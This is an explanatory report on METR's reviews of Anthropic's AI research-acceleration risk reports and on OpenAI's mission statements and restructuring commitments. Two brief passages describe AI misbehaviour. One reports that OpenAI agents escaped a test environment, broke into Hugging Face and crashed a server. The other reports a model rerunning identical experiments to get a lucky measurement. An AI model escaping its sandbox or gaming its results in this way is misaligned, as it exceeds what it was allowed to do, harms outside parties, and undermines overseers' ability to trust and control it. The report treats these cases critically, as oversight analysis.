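The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. METR saw the questions, which are not public. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards), and staff read in the introduction that their answers were a main input into "ruling out or in ASL-4". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could therefore tell what was at stake and what the company expected to hear. METR considered this a minor issue and did not object to stating the survey's purpose, but it recommended more neutral wording.

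METR also rated the follow-up conversations a minor issue. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes.

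The follow-ups would bias the results even if nobody felt any pressure. Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied more risk, but some of the eleven people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. Those mistakes would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with all sixteen people.

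One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the survey had one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a no. METR rated this a significant issue and proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer the question. The missing answer hardly changes the evidence about Opus 4.6, but outsiders could not have discovered it from the system card, which describes all five as having clarified their views.

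METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed, since a sample that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.83 to the power of 16 is about 0.05). METR was more worried about whether the staff could answer such a question at all. Its own trial with software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of forecasting how much three months of improvements could get out of a model that some of them may not have used for long. A larger sample would not correct an error that most of the staff shared.

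The written comments were probably more useful than the vote because they described specific weaknesses that could be checked again in a later survey. Staff told Anthropic that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context about the organization needed to set priorities.

### What a perfect survey would have missed

Two of the significant issues were about the argument itself. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, reasoning that if Claude could not automate AI research, it presumably could not automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as one based on comparisons between AI and human experts in each field. The order in which fields speed up isn't obvious. In METR's August comparison of public discoveries, the pace of discovery had increased far more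 for software vulnerabilities than for the category closest to AI research.

The other issue was that AI could speed up research enormously before automating all of it. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the overall direction. If that work had taken up most of the researchers' time, the speed-up could be large, even if every employee truthfully said that Claude could not replace a researcher.

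Anthropic's recommendations for the industry account for this possibility, defining the dangerous capability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. But its evidence was mostly about full automation. The survey did ask about productivity. The median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled it, and individual estimates ranged from a 30% to a 700% increase. The only evidence about the overall pace of progress was the estimate in which Anthropic had low confidence.

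### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR rated the main claims on three scales. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company's confidence matches its evidence. Adequacy of information covers whether the company explains the evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. On both scales, the ratings are "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" and "critical issue(s)". The third scale records whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from any source.

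| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
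| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

These ratings are from the second of the review's two versions, in which METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted answer. In the first version, METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

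METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's public record. People had been using the model for months, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

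METR's ratings are milder than its opinion of the argument. It rated no issue "critical," but it uses that rating only for a flaw severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Since it had other reasons to accept this conclusion, even a very poor survey might not have led to a "critical" rating. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

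The public record is good evidence about Opus 4.6, because so many people use the model that full automation of a field would be hard to miss. But Anthropic did not have that record when it decided to release the model, and no such record exists for a model that stays inside the company. When METR published its review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. In August Anthropic disclosed another, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

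### Access and the right to veto

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring of research speed. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also used material, including answers to more than two dozen questions, from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a March assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would undermine the organizations using it.

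The private evidence helped Anthropic's case. METR found the public summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with that evidence, apart from the problems it listed, and it counted examples of the model's mistakes as further evidence of low risk. It still needed outside evidence to accept that the risk was "very low", so publishing the private documents would not have been enough to support Anthropic's argument. METR did not assess whether the company was right to keep them private.

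METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, which METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. METR was allowed to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. For its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report*, METR obtained better terms, under which the companies had no right to approve publication.

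Anthropic allowed a review in which METR rejects the company's evidence, which suggests that the veto did not prevent serious criticism in this case. Readers can't know whether METR would have written anything differently without the veto.

### Corrections and later surveys

METR sent Anthropic both versions of the review on 27 April. The first covers the risk report as it stood that day, and the second leaves out two issues that METR expected Anthropic to fix. One was the miscounted answer. The other was that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word, which made the staff's doubts about the model sound slightly stronger than they were. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first version.

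It is unclear whether Anthropic made these corrections. METR was still expecting them when it published in May. In August, Anthropic raised one of its February risk ratings from very low to low, but The Next Web reports that this rating concerned chemical and biological weapons.

In its next survey, in April, Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview. It reported in the model's system card that one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that "a clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, but it published the answers without holding one, which avoided the one-sided follow-ups of the previous survey. The sample was still tiny, and the five worrying answers matched the number of initial answers Anthropic had queried for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview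 was a much stronger model. Since the results changed so little between the two models, the survey may not measure capability very well.

Anthropic also gave the survey less weight. Its main reason for thinking Mythos Preview could not automate the company's research was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admitted that the basis for it was hard to make clear to others. It supported the judgment with examples, including a session in which the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Outsiders can learn from such examples, but the examples give them even less to check than a survey, which at least has a fixed question and a count.

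By then Anthropic's policy also covered acceleration more explicitly. A model would reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic looked for acceleration by comparing recent gains on a capability index with earlier ones. It found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the period, but attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. METR had recommended publishing this general kind of evidence and had sent Anthropic its draft objections on 25 March. However, the February report had already mentioned acceleration, so METR may not have prompted the change.

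The chapter on AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on internal measures of acceleration and on external testing, but no separate section on a staff survey. Its summary cites METR's tests as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, by August the company was also scoring its models on a test of whether they could substitute for its researchers.

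## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic had to state whether it had reached its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the company describes the threshold there as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". That means AI would have to help the company make two years of progress in one. Checking this requires measuring the current pace, choosing an earlier period to compare it with, and working out how much of the difference is due to AI.

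In August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less sure of this than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the risk rating for automated research stayed the same, though "with noticeably less conviction". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly.

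METR later compared this public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, according to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was true, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and most readers would have guessed a lower number.

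### What Anthropic promised to do at the threshold

By the time AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's research, the company plans to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Both precautions make sense at this threshold because a thief who took such a model would get the speed-up too, and agents that do much of a company's research have many chances to interfere with it.

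In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this commitment in favour of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others kept moving fast.

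Tech Trenches accepted Kaplan's logic and found it worrying because the promise had lasted only until it became a disadvantage. The change also makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. Training stronger models after promising to pause would plainly break the promise, but a company that falls behind on its own roadmap can give itself a poor grade or revise the roadmap. So when METR began its work, reaching the threshold would have called for better safeguards, but Anthropic had no standing promise to stop if they were not ready.

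### The data METR saw

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration* on 5 November. They had much more evidence than in their review of the sixteen-person survey. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR says it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures on the computing power used for training, headcount, and records of which staff were credited with which advances. It also saw spending on AI agents, internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them.

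The team interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics that METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld other information as too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration, met with the team often, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have made sense of so much unfamiliar data without them, but their involvement also meant that employees of the company under review helped shape the evidence.

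Anthropic could have vetoed the earlier review. This time METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

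Models reach the top of most tests within a few years, so METR needed a measure that could combine old tests with new ones. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind the index, item response theory, is also common in exam design. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores under a formula like this:

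expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate it, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones. "Twice as fast" on such an index means gaining twice as many points a year, which doesn't necessarily mean that the models became useful twice as quickly.

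METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since around October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the earlier rate at about 15.5 points a year when it introduced Mythos Preview in April. At 1.9 times that rate, the scores would rise about 29 points a year.

Anthropic's range in April, from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, was much wider. *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes the 4.3 to starting the faster period at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so one unusually strong model could produce a very steep line. By November METR had about a year of data after the change. It also had three unreleased models, which is why its figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

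METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different sets of benchmarks, and some models left out. Almost every version showed progress at around twice the earlier rate. METR gave a wider range than the statistical interval in its overall conclusion, where it wrote that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration on "well-specified tasks" was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that, after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation shows that a jump could make about that much difference. By eye, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. Two months at the old rate would have added 2.6 points, so the jump was worth about 5.4. Without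 it, a gain of 29.5 points in a year falls to about 24, which is about 1.55 times the old rate.

The later models are some evidence against Ord's reading. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, but each new model should have lowered it if Mythos had been a single jump and progress had then returned to its old pace. However, those models could also have come from larger training runs, in which case the same doubt applies to them. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris instead replied that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact.

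The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so nearly all of METR's baseline comes from a time when the industry was already moving faster. But METR thought Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling would be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies instead of its own past. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

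### Where the 80% comes from

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress. If a company triples its training compute every year, its models will keep improving, but that steady growth will not increase the rate of improvement. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had also begun to grow faster, for example by a factor of nine a year.

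METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public part of the argument is based mainly on timing, what staff said, and the weakness of other explanations. The acceleration seems to begin around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers said AI had sped up work in their own areas, and one said they had found "very promising directions" by having Claude try many ideas at once.

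Anthropic's staff also answered informal polls on Slack. On average, users of the strongest internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In Greenblatt's rough model, if employees really were 12 times as productive, overall progress would be almost three times as fast, well above the estimate of 1.9.

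Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted. METR believed that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's April explanation, which attributed the gains up to Mythos Preview to something other than AI-accelerated research. The 80% figure is for October 2026, and METR thought AI's share had grown by then.

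A lasting acceleration is weaker evidence of automated research than it may seem, because an earlier long acceleration across the industry had a different cause. In 2024 companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that these models brought a one-off jump, then a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. One good idea from human researchers can apparently speed up progress for years. METR's records of who contributed to which advance might rule out another such idea at Anthropic, but readers have to take this on trust.

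OpenAI's progress also sped up in 2026, but the company explained it differently. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes a steep improvement in pretraining mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, in a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Both companies could be right, since they measured different things and may use AI differently. But if OpenAI sped up mostly for other reasons, it is harder to assume that AI was the main cause at Anthropic.

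### Was the threshold reached?

If the earlier pace counts as 1, a pace of 1.9 is an acceleration of 0.9. AI is responsible for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would bring the pace to about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. Even if AI had caused all of the acceleration, the pace would be only 1.9.

This calculation takes "80% of the acceleration" to mean 80% of the amount added to the old pace, which is the most natural reading. But Anthropic also described its threshold by comparing its research with the same research without AI. Subtracting AI's 0.72 from the current pace of 1.9 leaves a pace of 1.18 without AI, so research with AI progresses about 1.6 times as fast. The table gives both calculations for several estimates of the overall pace, with AI's share always at 80%.

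| Overall pace compared with the baseline | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Current pace compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord's estimate) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The overall pace would have to be 2.25 by the first method, or about 2.7 by the second, for AI's contribution to reach the threshold. Both are inside METR's interval, so the published figures suggest that Anthropic had probably not reached the threshold but can't rule it out. The figures may be slightly out of date, because 1.9 is an estimate for the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% is for the acceleration at the end of it. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further. If the pace in October was 2.3 rather than 1.9, AI's contribution had already reached the threshold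 by the first method.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed". A few days before the study, Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the definition, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on its current pace and on what it expected from its next models, which outsiders cannot assess. It said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do as a result.

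### More AI or more computing power

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people at rival companies, speaking for themselves. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes the dispute in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Sceptics such as David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that the study lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

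The point about spending is hard to evaluate because dollars and index points have no common unit. Spending has grown rapidly for years, including during METR's baseline. It could explain the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 in a way that led to better models. METR says this did not happen with training compute, but a company also needs compute to run experiments and the AI agents that help its researchers.

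Ball himself objects, correctly, that METR's finding on training compute leaves out inference compute, the computing power for running finished models. Every leading company has enormously increased its inference compute, and at Anthropic it runs the agents that do much of the coding, experiment design and data analysis. But when a company buys more computing power for agents and they speed up its research, AI is still doing the work. The objection is therefore better as a warning about the future than as a rival explanation. An acceleration that depends on buying more agent time could fade when the money runs short.

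Extra compute for experiments is a more serious rival explanation, because it would have helped human researchers even without better AI. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the compute for experiments, on top of its usual growth, makes research about 1.37 times as fast and overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. That would account for about a quarter of an acceleration of 0.9, slightly more than the 20% that METR leaves for all causes other than AI. This result is rough, but it shows how much the 80% that METR attributes to AI depends on figures that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

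On 4 December, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms, rather than more computing, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. This evidence supports METR's conclusion about training compute, but it comes from the company under study, and the figure for released models doesn't cover the unreleased ones that raised METR's estimate. It also weakens Ord's argument somewhat, unless Mythos was one of the exceptions that took 10^26 operations or more.

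But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is closer to the sceptics' view. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips. We also can't infer from the importance of algorithms whether people or AI systems came up with them. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, likewise thought more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the acceleration.

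METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, which makes the finding one of the hardest parts of the study for outsiders to judge.

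### Weak and strong recursion

Ball accepts that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic but thinks people are drawing the wrong conclusion. In what Ball calls weak recursion, a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself. This has happened many times, for example when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Ball considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, and asks who is specifying the tasks if Claude is getting better at well-specified ones.

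METR's account largely matches Ball's on this point. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that staff told METR AI was helping mainly as an assistant, and that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous weak recursion is and whether it is likely to turn into strong recursion.

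Ball grants that weak recursion could improve AI faster than anything so far and make the strongest systems considerably more dangerous within about a year, but opposes banning it because the same abilities could lead to new medicines and materials, and because companies rely on AI for their safety work. Those are reasonable objections to a ban, but they don't affect Anthropic's threshold, which is based on the pace of progress and can be reached while people still make every important decision. If new models arrive twice as fast, people have half as long to check each one, whether humans or AI chose the experiments.

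It is also unclear whether faster progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to grade, and Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in messy, real work. METR lists this emphasis on easily graded tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also gives reasons it may have underestimated it, which appear in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. One is that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. In mathematics, for instance, test scores had not started rising much faster even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

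### Relying on METR's judgement

METR acknowledged that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the people who saw everything found the evidence hard to interpret. Much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. The METR team had significant internal disagreements, and most of the staff on the project, but not all, concluded that progress had roughly doubled.

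There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, although they give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking to confirm an existing belief. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now admits to having been seriously wrong. Anthropic's interests are harder to read because it was about to sell shares, and faster progress could attract investors but also give governments a reason to intervene.

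Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep a new training method secret, but it is less convincing for totals and growth rates, which would reveal little about how Anthropic achieved them. When OpenAI published its pretraining scores later in November, it acknowledged that they would help competitors see where it stood, but decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

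Outsiders could also get a second opinion without publication. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants members of Congress to read METR's full report. A second group of reviewers could examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and estimate AI's share before seeing METR's estimate. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

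## OpenAI's mission statement and its Foundation's $25 billion pledge

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and can rewrite it. OpenAI has less freedom to change its mission because it began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI has therefore made its claims to benefit everyone in tax filings and in agreements with two state attorneys general, as well as on its website. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, backed one of these claims by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with more capable AI.

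### Whom OpenAI says it serves

American charities describe their mission each year on a tax form called Form 990. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, collected OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2020 OpenAI had removed the line about openness. For 2024, it shortened the statement to say only that its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

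Most of the criticism was about the removal of the word "safely", which had been in the statement for 2023. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argued that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if their mission didn't mention it. OpenAI said the words had "changed to serve the same goal". There is some support for this, because OpenAI had used the shorter mission in its Charter since 2018.

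The loss of "evenly" matters more for checking broad benefit. The phrase "as possible" left plenty of room for excuses, but economists have standard ways to measure how evenly a gain is spread. If AI doubled the incomes of the richest tenth of people and raised everyone else's by 1%, all of humanity would benefit, but the very uneven spread would have counted against OpenAI under the old statement.

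Deleting the phrase about financial return made the form more accurate, because the phrase was no longer true. In late 2024, OpenAI had accepted $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company.

In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and company directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

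In "Our principles", from April 2026, Altman kept OpenAI's mission but replaced the commitments under it. The table compares the promises that an outsider might try to check.

| Promise | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safer project near AGI | Yes, with a typical trigger | An expectation of sometimes working with governments and other AGI projects before going further | Weakened |
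| A fiduciary duty to humanity | "Primary" duty | Absent | Dropped |
| Minimize conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders | Yes | Absent | Dropped |
| Publish research | Most of it at the time, less in future | Absent | Dropped |
| Keep power from concentrating | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Also have key decisions about AI made democratically, and not only by AI companies | Strengthened |
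| Give people general AI | Absent | To "as many people as possible" | Added |
| Explain changes of principle | Absent | Be transparent about when, how and why | Added |

The last promise is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare two documents. OpenAI arguably broke it in the document that introduced it, because Altman doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the new document omits several of its commitments. OpenAI could reply that those commitments haven't changed, since the Charter is still on its website. In that case, the company has two sets of principles and hasn't said which one it would follow if they conflicted.

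OpenAI's offer to stop competing is also harder to invoke than it looks. The offer specifies a probability and a time period, but OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. Someone who believed Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI within two years, and trusted the company on safety, could have argued that OpenAI should start helping Anthropic. But the clause applies only to a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI doesn't have to stop competing as long as it believes it is ahead.

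### What became enforceable in October 2025

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would violate the duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries and exceed OpenAI's legal powers. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

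The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both reviewed the plan. OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised version. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That percentage measures ownership, though Gioino describes the deal as ceding 74% of control. The Foundation also holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

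The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each one, so directors can defend a wide range of decisions. The company must report to its shareholders on the public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

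Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over whether directors have struck the right balance. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion worth. If OpenAI were listed, $2 million worth would be enough, so an initial public offering would let many more people sue. People without shares can't sue over the balance, even though OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity". No Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing its public mission, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a 2025 article about the restructuring.

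The commitments to the attorneys general are stricter than this law. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

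The company must also publish the Charter, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. This gives the offer to stop competing more legal weight than anything in "Our principles". But both agreements refer to the Charter by its web address, and neither specifically requires OpenAI to warn anyone before it edits the page.

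California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case all of humanity. The fiduciary duty in the Charter therefore has a counterpart in law, but enforcing it falls mainly to the two attorneys general, both elected. Under the California agreement, senior people from the company meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board do so twice a year. Neither side has to publish what they discuss.

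The agreement also leaves some important decisions to the Foundation. Its board can give up the Class N shares, and with them its control of the company. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, but it doesn't need the state's permission. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its undertakings

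In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed twenty commitments from the two agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, potentially noncompliant on three, and "presumed compliant" on eight, where it had no sign of a breach but little or no direct evidence of compliance. Of the other four, OpenAI had partly met one, one was uncertain, and two were not yet due. Although the group opposed the restructuring, it found no clear breach. But even a team of lawyers could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

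One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

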